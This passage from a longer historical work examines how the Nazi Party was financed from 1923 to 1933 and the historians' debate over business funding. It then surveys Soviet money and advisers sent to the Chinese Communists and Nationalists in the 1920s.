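The steel heir Fritz Thyssen claimed to have made a larger gift of 100,000 gold marks, or about 120 wage-years, in October 1923. The claim comes from a ghostwritten memoir that historians distrust, and the money seems to have gone to General Erich Ludendorff, Hitler's ally, who may have passed on only part of it. Other industrialists were less willing to give. In 1922 Ernst von Borsig, who made locomotives and heavy machinery, tried to interest his Berlin colleagues in Hitler but raised little.

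During the putsch the Nazis also seized 14,605 trillion paper marks from two printing works. This was worth only 14,605 marks in the new currency, at the rate the government fixed later that month.

### A neighbourhood branch and its collection box, 1925 to 1930

Hitler refounded the party in February 1925. Members paid 50 pfennigs a month at first and 80 by the autumn of 1927. In most places the local branch kept part of this, but the Munich branches had to send all of it to party headquarters. In May 1925 the head of the branch in Munich's Schwabing district asked whether the city's branches could keep five pfennigs from each payment. Hitler and the party treasurer, Franz Xaver Schwarz, refused because headquarters urgently needed the money. A headquarters with generous secret backers is unlikely to have argued over five pfennigs.

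The cash books of the Nazi Party's Schwabing branch survive. *Die Finanzierung der Parteiarbeit*, a study of the party's finances in Munich, gives the branch's income and spending, excluding the dues it forwarded.

| Year | Income (marks) | Spending (marks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 3,500 | 3,300 |
| 1926 | 3,600 | 3,400 |
| 1927 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| 1928 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1929 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

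In every year but 1928, about a third of the income came from a box with a swastika on it, which members passed round or left by the door at their weekly meetings. If the branch met 50 times in 1925, the box brought in

3,500 ÷ 3 ÷ 50 ≈ 23 marks a meeting.

By 1929 this had fallen to about 7 marks. The rest came from gifts, admission charges, sales of propaganda and social evenings, which in 1928 raised about twice as much as the box. A worker earned roughly 1,500 marks in 1925 and 2,100 in 1929, so the branch's income fell from a little over two years of a worker's wages to about half a year's. Unpaid members put up posters and did much of the other work.

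Outside donors gave very little. The branch in Neuhausen, another district, listed 82 likely supporters, many of them shopkeepers and officials, but only seven gave anything, for a total of 6.50 marks. Headquarters raised more in October 1925, when it asked Schwabing's members for donations and offered donors a private invitation to meet Hitler. Within three days, 17 people had given 147 marks.

Even the dues were unreliable. In the summer of 1929 the Munich police estimated that at most 60 per cent of party members in Germany paid regularly. From the autumn of 1927 headquarters told branches to pay for every member on their books, whether or not the member had paid. At the end of 1929 the Schwabing branch had to use money from a special national levy to cover two months of missing dues.

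The Schwabing branch's accounts show that a branch could survive without a rich backer, although this one was shrinking. They are less informative about headquarters, which also earned money from Hitler's larger meetings, the *Völkischer Beobachter* and, by 1930, a compulsory accident fund. Members paid in about 30 pfennigs a month. The fund compensated men injured in street fights and usually took in more than it paid out.

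Headquarters did find one large donor in these years. Emil Kirdorf, who had run Germany's biggest coal company for decades, heard Hitler speak in Essen in April 1927 and met him privately that summer. Joseph Goebbels, the party's propaganda chief, wrote in his diary in 1936 that Hitler had once considered shooting himself over unpaid bills until Kirdorf gave him 100,000 marks. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister, told the same story. August Heinrichsbauer, a lobbyist who had carried money between the Ruhr coal and steel firms and the party, dated the gift to 1927.

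These accounts come from only two independent sources, because Goebbels and Speer both heard the story from Hitler. *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists* (Schönbach, 2024) counts them as three. Hitler was boastful and Heinrichsbauer was a lobbyist, but they had no common reason to invent the same sum, so Kirdorf probably did make the gift. The date is less certain because it depends on Heinrichsbauer alone.

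If a worker earned 1,750 marks in 1927, Kirdorf's gift equalled 57 years' wages. It was also more than sixty times Schwabing's income that year. According to Schönbach, it matched the party's entire 1927 budget as calculated by another historian. The gift may have saved the party from bankruptcy, but the Nazis received only 2.6 per cent of the vote in May 1928. That August, Kirdorf resigned from the party over its attacks on capitalism, though he continued to admire Hitler.

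### Elections on credit, 1930 to 1932

The Nazis won 18 per cent of the vote in September 1930 and 37 per cent in July 1932. Membership reached about 800,000 in 1931. More members meant more dues, and the Munich branches, which had finally won the right to keep a share in October 1929, benefited too. *Die Finanzierung der Parteiarbeit* estimates their share for 1930, if all 3,500 or so members paid in full, at

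3,500 × 0.25 × 12 = 10,500 marks.

The same method gives 72,000 marks for 1932, with 10,000 members and a share of 60 pfennigs. The true figure was much lower, because that share applied only from the autumn and many members were unemployed or behind on their dues. The party also asked its members in the region for three special levies that year, seven marks in all, but collected only a fraction of the money.

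The party was unusually good at making money from its supporters. It sold uniforms, badges, advertising in its newspaper, and brass knuckles and first aid kits for the SA. The SA also earned royalties from its own brand of cigarettes. Joll reports that one meeting in the 1930 campaign made a profit of 10,000 marks, about half of what the police thought an ordinary party needed for its whole campaign.

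Few meetings did as well as that. The party planned about 34,000 meetings for the last four weeks of the 1930 campaign. If each had made 100 marks, they would have brought in 3.4 million. But another Munich branch had cleared only 5 to 10 marks an evening in 1925, and at that rate 34,000 meetings would have made 170,000 to 340,000 marks. Much of the uncertainty about how far the party funded itself comes from not knowing what an average meeting earned.

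The party's spending also rose quickly. In 1930 it bought a mansion in Munich for its headquarters, partly with a levy on members and partly with a loan of about 300,000 marks that Thyssen arranged through a Dutch bank. In 1932 it fought two rounds of a presidential election, two national elections and several state elections. Printers, landlords and uniform makers helped finance it by giving it credit, though they expected to be paid. By November, when the party lost 34 of its 230 seats, it was deeply in debt, and that winter SA men collected money in the streets. Writers have put the debt at 12 million marks or more, but nobody has produced accounts that confirm this.

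### Turner's case

Many people on the left at the time believed that big business was paying for Hitler's campaigns, and the Nuremberg trials of industrialists after the war seemed to confirm it. The American historian Henry Ashby Turner had doubted this since the 1960s. He and Horst Matzerath first set out the alternative in detail in *Die Selbstfinanzierung der NSDAP 1930-1932* (1977), which Turner followed with *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985). Turner argued that the party largely financed itself and that most large firms gave more to its conservative rivals. He accepted that some businessmen gave money to the Nazis, but thought that most of them ran smaller firms or were managers acting for themselves.

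Turner thought that when large firms did give, they were usually buying protection. An executive of the chemical company IG Farben told the Nuremberg tribunal that such payments were "insurance premiums". Some donors gave to individual Nazis they considered moderate, hoping to strengthen them against the party's anti-capitalists. According to *Henry Ashby Turner, Jr. (1932–2008)* (Smith, 2009), Turner found that this kind of giving peaked in the summer of 1932 and then fell sharply. The Nazis' first breakthrough had come almost two years earlier, so if Turner was right, the donors were following the party's success.

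Much of Turner's book traces famous stories back to weak sources. For example, historians often cited a list of about 25 businessmen who attended a rally that the Nazis and other right-wing groups held at Bad Harzburg in October 1931. Turner found that the list came from a single news agency report, and that only one man on it, Ernst Brandi of the Ruhr mining association, was a powerful industrialist.

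Hitler's speech to the Industry Club in Düsseldorf in January 1932 got its reputation as a triumph from a 1934 book by Otto Dietrich, the Nazi press chief. In a later memoir, Dietrich wrote that a collection at the door had raised only insignificant sums. Turner preferred the later version. Joll pointed out that by then Dietrich might have had reasons to play down businessmen's enthusiasm for Hitler, so neither account settles what the audience thought.

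Turner persuaded most of his colleagues. Alan Bullock, whose biography of Hitler was among the books Turner criticised, wrote in The New York Review of Books in November 1985 that members and sympathisers had been the party's main source of money. He also thought writers had exaggerated the importance of Thyssen and Kirdorf. Bullock's agreement carries some weight because he was giving up a view he had helped popularise.

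### Abraham's footnotes

David Abraham, a young historian at Princeton, had published a different explanation in 1981. In *The Collapse of the Weimar Republic* he argued that the economic interests of heavy industry, exporters, large landowners and peasants were too divided to support any stable democratic government. The compromise between employers and unions that had held from about 1925 to 1928 broke down. Abraham wrote that the dominant classes eventually saw the Nazis as the best available support for their position. His argument could hold even if they had not paid for the party's rise.

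Turner attacked the book's scholarship, and Gerald Feldman and Ulrich Nocken then found more errors than he had. The charges listed by the Claremont Review of Books, a conservative journal that was hostile to the book, include

- a letter that Abraham misdated, so that it appeared to give reactions to a meeting that took place five days later,
- a letter he attributed to a man who had died five months before its date, and
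- an added "not" that reversed the meaning of a quotation.

Nocken found mistakes on 98 of the book's 327 pages and in all but four of the 70 footnotes he checked. Smith writes that many of the misquotations arose because Abraham translated documents as he read them in the archives and later mistook his paraphrases for quotations. Abraham admitted some errors but said they hardly affected his argument. The dispute ended his career as a historian of Germany.

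Joll had praised the book's scholarship in 1982 and withdrew the praise three years later. But when he reread the book, he still thought well of its chapters on agriculture, conflicts within industry and the breakdown of relations between employers and unions. That seems a fair judgement of the ideas, though anyone who wants to use them now has to find evidence elsewhere. Abraham's failures also did not prove Turner right about the party's income, because Abraham had said his book was not mainly about individual businessmen and the Nazis.

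### The coal owners' secret fund

Schönbach, a German historian who finished his doctorate in 2012, has made the most detailed archival case against Turner. He concentrates on the coal owners of the Ruhr and traces more than forty meetings between Hitler and businessmen from February 1926 to February 1933. Turner died in 2008, before he could respond to Schönbach.

Schönbach and Turner disagree first about who the coal owners were. Schönbach says that Turner treated them as minor figures on the edge of heavy industry. He uses the membership lists of the Ruhr mining association to show that the men on its board also ran the largest steel companies. They included Thyssen and Albert Vögler, who chaired the two boards of Vereinigte Stahlwerke, which made about 40 per cent of Germany's steel. This evidence is convincing and makes it harder to dismiss Thyssen as an eccentric.

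Schönbach also challenges Turner's picture of Kirdorf as an embittered man of eighty without access to other people's money. Kirdorf sat on the mining association's executive committee until at least 1930, and in 1927 more than 300 guests marched to his villa by torchlight for his birthday. Schönbach infers that the 100,000 marks came from the association because Kirdorf's own income was too small. This is plausible, but he cites no record of the payment.

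His most important discovery concerns a secret political fund. The association collected 12 pfennigs for every ton of coal its members mined, and left 80 per cent of its income out of its official statements. The Ruhr produced about 107 million tons in 1930, which at that rate would have raised

107 million × 0.12 ≈ 12.8 million marks.

Heinrichsbauer said that the mining industry paid the Nazis regular subsidies from the spring of 1931. In a private letter that June, the mining association's managing director told its chairman, Brandi, that the conservative politician Alfred Hugenberg was worried about "the large donations from the mining association to Hitler". This is strong evidence that the association was a covert sponsor, because both men knew what it was paying and had no reason to mislead each other. But the letter does not include a figure, and Schönbach says that nobody can now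 determine the total. The 12.8 million was the possible income of a fund with many political uses, so it cannot be used as an estimate of what the Nazis received.

For 1932 Schönbach can list particular gifts from the Ruhr. The wage-years here assume that a worker earned 1,600 marks, another rough figure.

| Source of the money | Marks | Wage-years |
|---|---|---|
| Otto Wolff, industrialist | 185,800 | 116 |
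| Mine owners' employers' association | 150,000 | 94 |
| Fritz Thyssen, through an industry official | 100,000 | 63 |
| Election fund of large firms | 100,000 | 63 |
| Friedrich Flick, industrialist | about 100,000 | 63 |
| Payment through Walther Funk | 30,000 | 19 |

These add up to about 665,000 marks, or 416 wage-years. The evidence for them varies in quality. Wolff drew up his list in October 1933, when a businessman might have wanted to look generous to the Nazis. Flick gave his figure in November 1946, when he had good reason to understate it.

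Schönbach compares the total with the 1.92 million marks that headquarters kept from members' dues that year, which makes the gifts look large, at about 35 per cent. But the regions and branches kept the other 60 per cent of the dues, and if we count those as well, the proportion drops to 14 per cent. Schönbach also estimates that the party spent 34 million marks in 1932. On that figure, the documented Ruhr gifts covered

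665,000 ÷ 34 million ≈ 2 per cent

of its spending.

He concludes that only very rich donors could have supplied most of the missing millions. This does not follow, because the only possible sources of income he considers are dues, outside funding and the party's newspapers, which lost money. He leaves out admission charges, collections and sales, and the party also ran up large debts. Some of the gap may well have been secret gifts, since donors often handed over cash in person, but we can't identify the source of the money from a gap in the accounts.

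Two insiders gave lower totals after the war. Walther Funk, a financial journalist who introduced Nazi leaders to industrialists, said that Ruhr industry had given no more than a million marks in 1931 and 1932. Heinrichsbauer put the total at 500,000 to 600,000 marks from 1930 to the beginning of 1933. Schönbach argues that such testimony is always too low, and he is right that Heinrichsbauer's figure is hard to reconcile with the gifts Schönbach lists for 1932 alone. But those gifts add up to well below Funk's limit. Schönbach's other evidence is a payment of a million marks in February 1933, when Hitler was already chancellor.

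Turner and Schönbach also interpret some of the same facts differently. The mining association paid Gregor Strasser, who ran the party's organisation, 10,000 marks a year, or about six wage-years. Turner argues that businessmen supported men like Strasser to restrain the party's radicals. Schönbach points out that Strasser was responsible for much of the anti-capitalist propaganda, and concludes that the coal owners had stopped taking it seriously. A letter from Heinrichsbauer to Strasser in September 1932 fits both readings. Heinrichsbauer complained on behalf of several industrialists about the propaganda, but accepted that it might meet a temporary need.

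Schönbach has shown that the coal owners were closer to Hitler than Turner allowed and that some of them paid him regularly, but not that they made the party large. By his own chronology, the regular subsidies began in the spring of 1931, half a year after more than six million Germans had voted for the party. A police report from January 1931 mentions two earlier gifts, of 700,000 and 400,000 marks, but Schönbach considers the sums doubtful.

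### Share prices after January 1933

Ferguson and Voth, in *Betting on Hitler* (2008), approached the question through the Berlin stock exchange. They collected the prices of 789 securities issued by 751 firms and asked whether firms with links to the Nazis did better once Hitler was in office. They counted a businessman or firm as connected if he or it

- had given money to the party, Hitler or Hermann Göring, or
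- had given political support at a crucial moment, for example by signing a petition for Hitler's appointment or by joining or paying for a group that advised him on economics.

Ferguson and Voth also counted the businessmen who attended a meeting with Hitler on 20 February 1933. They looked for all these people on the firms' management and supervisory boards. About one firm in seven had a connection, and these firms made up 56 per cent of the stock market's value. Between January and March 1933 their shares rose by about 7 per cent on average, while other firms' shares hardly moved. After adjusting for other differences, they put the advantage at 5 to 8 per cent.

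This is good evidence that investors expected the new government to favour firms with connections to the party. It does not measure donations, because a firm counted as connected regardless of how much it had given, if anything, and one man could connect every company on whose board he sat. Large firms had more prominent directors and were more likely to be invited to the February meeting, which helps explain why the connected firms, one in seven of the total, accounted for more than half the market's value. Ferguson and Voth obtained the same results when they counted only firms whose chairman or deputy chairman attended that meeting, so the price effect does not depend on the broad definition. But a rise in share prices after Hitler took office cannot show who had funded the party before then.

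### Political help, and a fund for a party in office

Some of the help businessmen gave Hitler cost them little. In November 1932, just after the Nazis lost votes, a group of businessmen and landowners petitioned President Paul von Hindenburg to make him chancellor. Thyssen signed, but most leading industrialists did not. Hindenburg appointed General Kurt von Schleicher instead, so the petition failed, at least at first.

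A meeting on 4 January 1933 at the house of the Cologne banker Kurt von Schröder mattered more. There Hitler and Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, began to work out how to replace Schleicher. Many writers assumed that Schröder was acting for German finance. Turner argued that he was a fairly small banker who happened to know both men, and Joll found this wholly convincing. In the diary he published in 1934, Goebbels wrote that the party's finances had improved overnight in mid-January, but no document connects this with Schröder or his guests.

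Schönbach adds that Thyssen, Vögler and Fritz Springorum, the head of the steel firm Hoesch, urged Hindenburg that month to clear the way for Hitler. His source is Günther Gereke, a government official close to the president, whose memoirs were published in 1970 in East Berlin, where publishers welcomed evidence against capitalists. A letter Springorum wrote to Papen on 24 January is better evidence of his views. In it he asked for a stable national government that included the Nazis, which did not necessarily mean he wanted Hitler to lead it.

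Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January. On 20 February about 25 industrialists and bankers came to Göring's official residence in Berlin, where Hitler told them that democracy and private enterprise were incompatible. Göring said the sacrifice would be easier if they realised that the election on 5 March would be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred. The banker Hjalmar Schacht then asked for a campaign fund of three million marks. Springorum wrote the next day that Hitler had probably won the complete approval of everyone present.

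The fund was worth about 1,875 wage-years, more than four times the total Ruhr gifts that Schönbach could document for 1932. Bank records that prosecutors later used at Nuremberg show that about two million marks, most of the promised money, had arrived by mid-March. The Nazis and their conservative partners won a narrow majority, but the fund's effect on the election is hard to judge because by polling day the government had also arrested thousands of Communists, suspended civil liberties and made SA men auxiliary policemen.

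## Soviet money and advisers for both Chinese parties in the 1920s

The Bolsheviks had needed outside help in 1917, but by 1920 they were giving it to others. Much of it went through the Communist International (Comintern), which they had founded in Moscow in 1919 to direct and fund communist parties abroad. In China they paid two parties at once. They helped set up the Communist Party, and they armed the Nationalists (Kuomintang), Sun Yat-sen's older and much larger party, which was based in the southern city of Canton. Warlords ruled most of the country, and foreign powers recognised whichever warlord held Peking.

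### Voitinsky, Maring and the first congress

In the spring of 1920 Bolshevik officials in Siberia sent Grigory Voitinsky to China to look for allies. In Peking he met Li Dazhao, the university librarian, who sent him to Shanghai to see Chen Duxiu, the editor of the magazine *New Youth* and one of the country's best-known radicals. The main study of the money is a two-part survey by the historian Yang Kuisong (2004), *1920－1940年代莫斯科為中共提供財政援助情況概述*, which draws on Russian and Chinese archives. Yang found that the Siberian officials sent a courier to Shanghai with diamonds worth 100,000 US dollars to sell, though nobody has established how much they sold for. He also found that the officials sent Voitinsky money more than once, including one delivery of 2,000 dollars.

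By August, Voitinsky was reporting good progress. He and four Chinese had formed a "revolutionary bureau" in Shanghai with its own printing works, and the bureau's news agency was supplying 31 Chinese newspapers. Chen's group became the first communist cell, and others soon formed in Peking, Changsha, Wuhan, Jinan and Canton.

Voitinsky left around the end of the year, and the money stopped. According to a Comintern official in Siberia, the work in China came to a standstill in late January 1921, and he had to borrow to get the presses running again. Li Hanjun, who was looking after the Shanghai group while Chen worked in Canton, told a visiting comrade, Bao Huiseng, that the people and the money had gone and nothing could be done. Bao wanted to go to Canton to fetch Chen, but could not afford the fare until friends paid it. The Peking group was better off because Li Dazhao gave it 80 yuan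 a month from his salary. If a Shanghai factory worker earned about 180 yuan a year, a rough figure for the 1920s, his gift came to

80 × 12 ÷ 180 ≈ 5 wage-years each year.

In June 1921 the Comintern sent Henk Sneevliet to China. He was a Dutch communist who used the name Maring and had organised in the Dutch East Indies. He and a Russian colleague pressed China's communist groups to hold a founding congress. Delegates later recalled that the Shanghai group sent each of them 100 yuan for the journey, more than a worker earned in half a year, and historians generally assume that the money came from Maring. The congress opened on 23 July in a house in Shanghai's French Concession, with 12 or 13 Chinese delegates representing fifty-odd members. After a stranger walked in, they fled and finished their business on a hired boat at Jiaxing. They elected Chen Duxiu as secretary in his absence.

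Chen's own accounts record Comintern money from October 1921, about a month after he came back to Shanghai, so if he refused it at first, he did not do so for long. In 1979 Bao, then in his eighties, recalled Chen insisting that the party must not take the Third International's money because it would then be under someone else's control. Yang considers this memoir unreliable, but Chen may well have said something of the kind, since he was proud and quarrelled with Maring in the autumn of 1921.

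### Whether a party would have formed without Moscow

Historians disagree about whether these agents created the party or only helped it. Liu (2000) argues in *The Origins of the Chinese Communist Party* that the party resulted from Bolshevik political direction and financial support. He describes many emissaries between 1918 and 1921 who gave newspapers free copy, published communist booklets and courted anarchists and Nationalists as well as Marxists. In his account, Li Dazhao and Chen became Bolsheviks and founded a party only after these agents had persuaded and instructed them. He rejects the official Chinese view that the party grew out of Marxist ideas and the labour movement, because neither had spread far by 1921.

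In *From Friend to Comrade*, Hans van de Ven suggests that a unified communist party would eventually have emerged in China without the Comintern. In his view, the party of the early 1920s was a loose set of regional groups and became Leninist only around 1927. Arif Dirlik stresses the anarchists, who dominated Chinese radicalism and turned to Lenin's methods after their own social experiments had failed. The Japanese historian Ishikawa Yoshihiro found that the party's founders learned their Marxism largely from Japanese books, and that much of what they knew about Soviet Russia came from English-language publications that reached them through the United States.

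Part of this dispute is about definitions. As Ishikawa points out, the Comintern ruled in 1920 that parties wishing to join must call themselves communist, so the name in effect marked a branch of the Comintern. Somebody had used the name "Chinese Communist Party" as early as 1912, but no historian dates the party from then. If only a branch of the Comintern counts, Liu's view that the party could not have formed without the Comintern is true merely by definition.

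The early months of 1921 give some indication of what Chinese radicals could have done with their own resources. When the money ran out, the groups stopped publishing and travelling, but they still existed when Maring arrived. Foreign money therefore explains how groups hundreds of miles apart, some of which could not pay for a boat ticket, became a national party that year, but not why their members were communists. Van de Ven may be right that the groups would have formed a national party later anyway, but a party founded in 1925, say, would have missed the alliance with the Nationalists that made the Communists important.

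### Chen's accounts

Chen's first financial report, from June 1922, covers nine months. The party had spent 17,655 yuan, of which 16,655 came from the Comintern and 1,000 from its own collections. Moscow's share was therefore

16,655 ÷ 17,655 ≈ 94 per cent.

The Chinese Communist Party, which had fewer than 200 members, spent about 10,000 yuan on organising workers and most of the rest on printing and a labour congress. At this rate, it would have spent about 131 wage-years over a full year, close to the 144 that the Bolshevik leadership had planned to spend in 1909.

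A budget for late 1922, which survives among Maring's papers, proposed 2,030 yuan a month for labour work, publishing and the office, including at least 980 yuan, nearly half, for staff wages. That December a Comintern official trimmed the party's plans and allowed most organisers 20 yuan a month, somewhat more than a factory worker earned. In 1923 Moscow sent about 15,000 yuan for the party itself, and the Red International of Labour Unions, the Comintern's trade union arm, paid separately for much of the labour work.

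In June 1923 Maring complained to the Comintern that the Chinese Communist Party had 420 members, of whom fewer than one in ten paid dues, and that nearly all its work depended on foreign money. He added that most members had no job and so had little contact with people who did. The Hunan branch, which raised about half its own funds, complained that comrades elsewhere were living well on money from Moscow. Maring still supported Chen's request for a larger subsidy, because warlord troops had crushed a railway strike that February and the party was in trouble.

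The Chinese Communist Party depended on Comintern money. In the autumn of 1923 the Comintern sent nothing for about three months, so the party's workers' weekly came out late and another periodical, *Qianfeng*, closed. Yang reproduces Chen's most detailed report, which gives the party's average income in 1924 as about 2,960 yuan a month. Local branches sent in some 1,600 yuan over the whole year, so Moscow's agents were still supplying about 95 per cent of the party's income, including loans.

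On 30 May 1925 police under British command shot demonstrators in Shanghai, and a wave of strikes and boycotts followed. The party grew from under 1,000 members at the start of that year to about 10,000 in 1926. Yang concludes that the party's activity broadly rose and fell with the subsidy, but the subsidy can't explain this jump. The party's ordinary funds were only about 5,000 yuan higher in 1925 than in 1924, and Moscow raised them substantially after the new members had joined. The earlier payments may still have mattered, because they had kept organisers and presses in Shanghai until the protests began.

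### Why the Nationalists got more

Soviet leaders were interested in Sun Yat-sen before the Chinese Communist Party existed. *Between the Kuomintang and the CPC* (Gerasimov, 2022) begins with a letter of 1 August 1918 in which the Soviet foreign commissar told Sun that their revolutions had the same aims. In 1921, when the Communists had about 56 members, the Nationalists claimed more than 200,000. The Nationalists also had a government of sorts in Canton, which Soviet diplomats could use to put pressure on Peking. Japan, which had fought Russia in 1904 and backed politicians in Peking, would find a united China harder to bully.

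Sun had other sponsors in mind. He asked the United States, Britain and Japan for money and recognition, and they refused. In January 1923 he reached an agreement in Shanghai with Adolf Joffe, the same diplomat who had boasted of arming German revolutionaries in 1918. Their joint statement said that the Soviet system did not suit China, and Sun accepted that Soviet troops need not leave Outer Mongolia at once. That spring the Soviet leaders promised him two million Mexican dollars, the silver coin that circulated in China at about the value of a yuan, in instalments and with weapons to follow. In wage-years the promise came to

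2,000,000 ÷ 180 ≈ 11,000.

Gerasimov concludes that ideology was only a cover for Soviet state interests. That fits the bargain over Mongolia, but it doesn't explain why Moscow paid the Communists more than ever after 1927, when they were in hiding and of no use to Soviet diplomats.

Mikhail Borodin, a Bolshevik who had lived for years in Chicago, reached Canton in October 1923 as Sun's political adviser. He found that the Nationalists had "completely ceased to exist" as an organised force. Generals nominally allied with Sun had divided Guangdong province among themselves and kept its taxes. Borodin rebuilt the party on Bolshevik lines, with a hierarchy of branches under a central committee, and a congress approved the plan in January 1924. Communists joined the Nationalist Party as individuals while keeping their own organisation. This alliance, known as the First United Front, lasted until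 1927.

### The Whampoa Academy

Sun also needed soldiers who would obey him. In the early summer of 1924 the Nationalists opened a military academy on Whampoa island, near Canton, under Chiang Kai-shek, an officer who had visited Moscow the year before. The Russian historian Alexander Yurkevich (2011), who worked through the advisers' accounts, found only indirect evidence of Soviet funds in the spring of 1924, although many histories say the academy was founded with Soviet money. The evidence of Soviet aid is better from October, when the Soviet ship *Vorovsky* delivered weapons to the academy, usually put at about 8,000 rifles.

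The accounts for 13 November to 12 December 1924 show that the advisers spent about 80,900 Hong Kong dollars, each worth about the same as a Mexican dollar or a gold rouble. About a quarter covered the advisers' own upkeep. Most of the rest went to troops and schools, including 47,000 of the less valuable Canton dollars for Whampoa and the two regiments Chiang was forming there. According to a note on the plans for the following weeks, the local Communists had submitted no budget but could have an advance of up to 1,000 Canton dollars. They also benefited indirectly, because the advisers paid for political courses and peasant work in which Communists were prominent.

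By that December the group had posts for 48 people, including 39 advisers and instructors. Its military head was Vasily Blyukher, a Red Army commander who went by Galin. He earned about 401 Hong Kong dollars a month, roughly twice a Nationalist colonel's pay. The group's salaries would cost more than 200,000 dollars a year, nearly six times the Chinese Communist Party's income. Whampoa trained roughly 5,000 officers in its first four classes, the last of which graduated in 1926.

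*Moscow – Canton, the 1920's* (Yurkevich, 2013), a later book by the same historian, traces the aid into 1927. His figures can be compared with Yang's, though the Nationalist figures mix promises, approvals and actual spending.

| Year | Communists' ordinary funds (yuan) | Communist members | Soviet aid to the Nationalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | 6,600 | 170 | No payment recorded |
| 1922–23 | 15,000 | 380 | 2 million Mexican dollars promised |
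| 1924 | 35,000 | 700 | First arms shipment; about 57,000 Hong Kong dollars spent on troops and schools in one month |
| 1925 | 40,000 | 900 | 477,000 roubles approved for Chiang's troops; arms worth 3.04 million roubles on two years' credit |
| 1926 | 72,000 | 10,000 | More arms, total uncertain |
| 1927 | 180,000 | 58,000 | Loan of 2 million roubles approved in April for the central bank in Hankou |

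The Communist column leaves out most of the money for strikes, relief and risings, which is why its first figure is lower than the income Chen reported. The gap is still wide, since the 1925 grant for Chiang's troops was about twelve times the Communists' ordinary funds for the year, and the arms on credit were worth more than six times the grant. Yurkevich found that Moscow had decided to make large deliveries, but he found no evidence of any in the first half of 1925. He thinks shipments picked up later that year.

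He also considers the aid modest in absolute terms. It mattered because it came when Sun had no dependable army, and because it went to a few new institutions instead of to all the generals. Chiang's army received the money early in its existence, though the party it belonged to was already thirty years old.

### How the sponsor lost control

Borodin and Blyukher intended Whampoa to train officers who would eventually move the Nationalist army to the left. Chiang took the rifles and the money and tolerated communist societies among his cadets, but gave neither the advisers nor the Communists much influence over his regiments. He also refused to let Sun send the regiments north on an early campaign. In the spring of 1925, with Blyukher's planning, they defeated a rival general east of Canton. Sun died in March, and in June Nationalist forces drove out the worst of their nominal allies. By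 the autumn Chiang was the strongest general in Guangdong.

Blyukher's successor, Nikolai Kuibyshev, tried to use the aid as leverage. Blyukher had favoured Chiang's corps, but Kuibyshev wanted to share Soviet supplies evenly among the Nationalist corps and put Russians in charge of the army's central offices. On 20 March 1926 Chiang declared martial law in Canton, arrested Communists and surrounded the advisers' quarters. The Soviet government could have cut off his aid, but it had no other army to back in southern China, so it recalled Kuibyshev and withdrew its people from command posts. Two months later the Soviet leadership resolved to give the Communists more money and people, perhaps as insurance.

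That July Chiang launched the Northern Expedition, the campaign to unite China, against Moscow's advice. Blyukher came back to plan the operations, and the army reached the Yangtze within months. Soviet aid then mattered less, because each captured province brought taxes and local armies that changed sides. In April 1927 bankers and merchants in Shanghai, some of them under pressure, lent Chiang several million yuan, and he could now pay his soldiers without Borodin's help.

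Borodin, meanwhile, was backing a rival Nationalist government at Wuhan. According to Yurkevich, he plotted to have Chiang arrested, took Blyukher off military planning, and stopped the military advisers from reporting to the Soviet embassy. Leaders in Moscow lost their only independent check on what he told them. In early April, Stalin assured a party meeting that the Communists could squeeze Chiang like a lemon and throw him away.

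Communist-led workers had taken Shanghai for the Nationalists on 21 March. According to Yang, they had about 13,000 yuan for the rising by 5 March. The Russians had agreed to provide 7,000 of it, and the Nationalists had agreed to give 5,000 for strikers. On 12 April Chiang's troops, with gunmen from the Green Gang, a criminal syndicate, disarmed the workers' pickets and began killing Communists. The Wuhan government broke with the Communists in July, and Borodin returned to the Soviet Union.

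### Why the losses were so heavy

The party had about 58,000 members that spring and, by most accounts, lost four-fifths of them within the year. Zhou (2023), in *How the first revolution affected the second*, asks why this defeat was so much bloodier than anything the Bolsheviks had suffered before 1917. He compares the lives of 101 Chinese leaders elected to the central bodies between 1921 and 1928 with those of 102 leading Bolsheviks. He writes in the abstract that the Nationalists killed the entire central leadership, which can't be right because Chen, Mao and Zhou Enlai all survived. In the article, he writes that most of the leaders were executed or otherwise killed in a repression that lasted until the early 1930s.

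Zhou traces the disaster to the Bolsheviks' success. The Chinese leaders had learned a heroic version of 1917 that left out its retreats and compromises, so they were unprepared for a coup. Soviet advisers had helped the Nationalists put the army, police, courts and prisons under the party's leaders, who could then kill without legal restraint. Fear of Bolshevism had also led Japan and the British colonies in South-East Asia to tighten their borders, so Chinese Communists had no refuge like the ones Lenin had found in Geneva and Zurich. They could go to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet authorities sent them back to carry on the revolution.

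His point about refuge is persuasive, since the Bolshevik leadership survived the years after 1907 largely by living abroad. The argument about the Nationalist apparatus is weaker. Chiang relied on gangsters in Shanghai, and in Changsha that May a regimental commander attacked the Communists largely on his own initiative. In the north, the warlord Zhang Zuolin, who had no Soviet advisers, hanged Li Dazhao in April. Yurkevich also finds that the Northern Expedition had undone much of the central control that the advisers had built. Soviet aid had certainly supplied the core of Chiang's army. Without that aid, he might never have reached Shanghai, but the Communists might not have grown to 58,000 members before the attacks either.

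Some of the aid to the Nationalists later helped the Communists. On 1 August 1927, Communist officers led about 20,000 Nationalist troops in a mutiny at Nanchang, which their party now counts as the birth of its army. Several later Red Army commanders, including Zhou Enlai and Lin Biao, had taught or trained at Whampoa.

Ten days after the Nanchang mutiny, the Soviet leadership approved 15,000 rifles, ten million cartridges, 30 machine guns and four mountain guns for the mutineers, who were to collect them at the port of Swatow. It had already sent 300,000 dollars to its representatives in Wuhan for the same plan. The mutineers held Swatow for about a week before the Nationalists drove them out, but no ship arrived with the weapons.

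### The stipend and the countryside

After the break, the Communists were Moscow's only client in China, and payments rose quickly. The second part of Yang's survey puts the party's ordinary funds at about 440,000 yuan in 1928, or 2,400 wage-years, and at 400,000 to 450,000 in each of the next three years. International Red Aid, the Comintern's fund for prisoners and their families, provided another 131,000 dollars in the first ten months of 1928.

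In mid-1928 the Chinese Communist Party asked for much more money, close to two million yuan plus an emergency reserve of a million. Osip Pyatnitsky, who ran the Comintern's secret payments, complained to Stalin that the Chinese had multiplied the number of counties by a fixed sum without saying whether each county had a committee. He wrote that in his experience, the more money foreign parties got, the less they tried to reach the masses, and that meeting these demands would bury the party. Stalin approved part of the request anyway.

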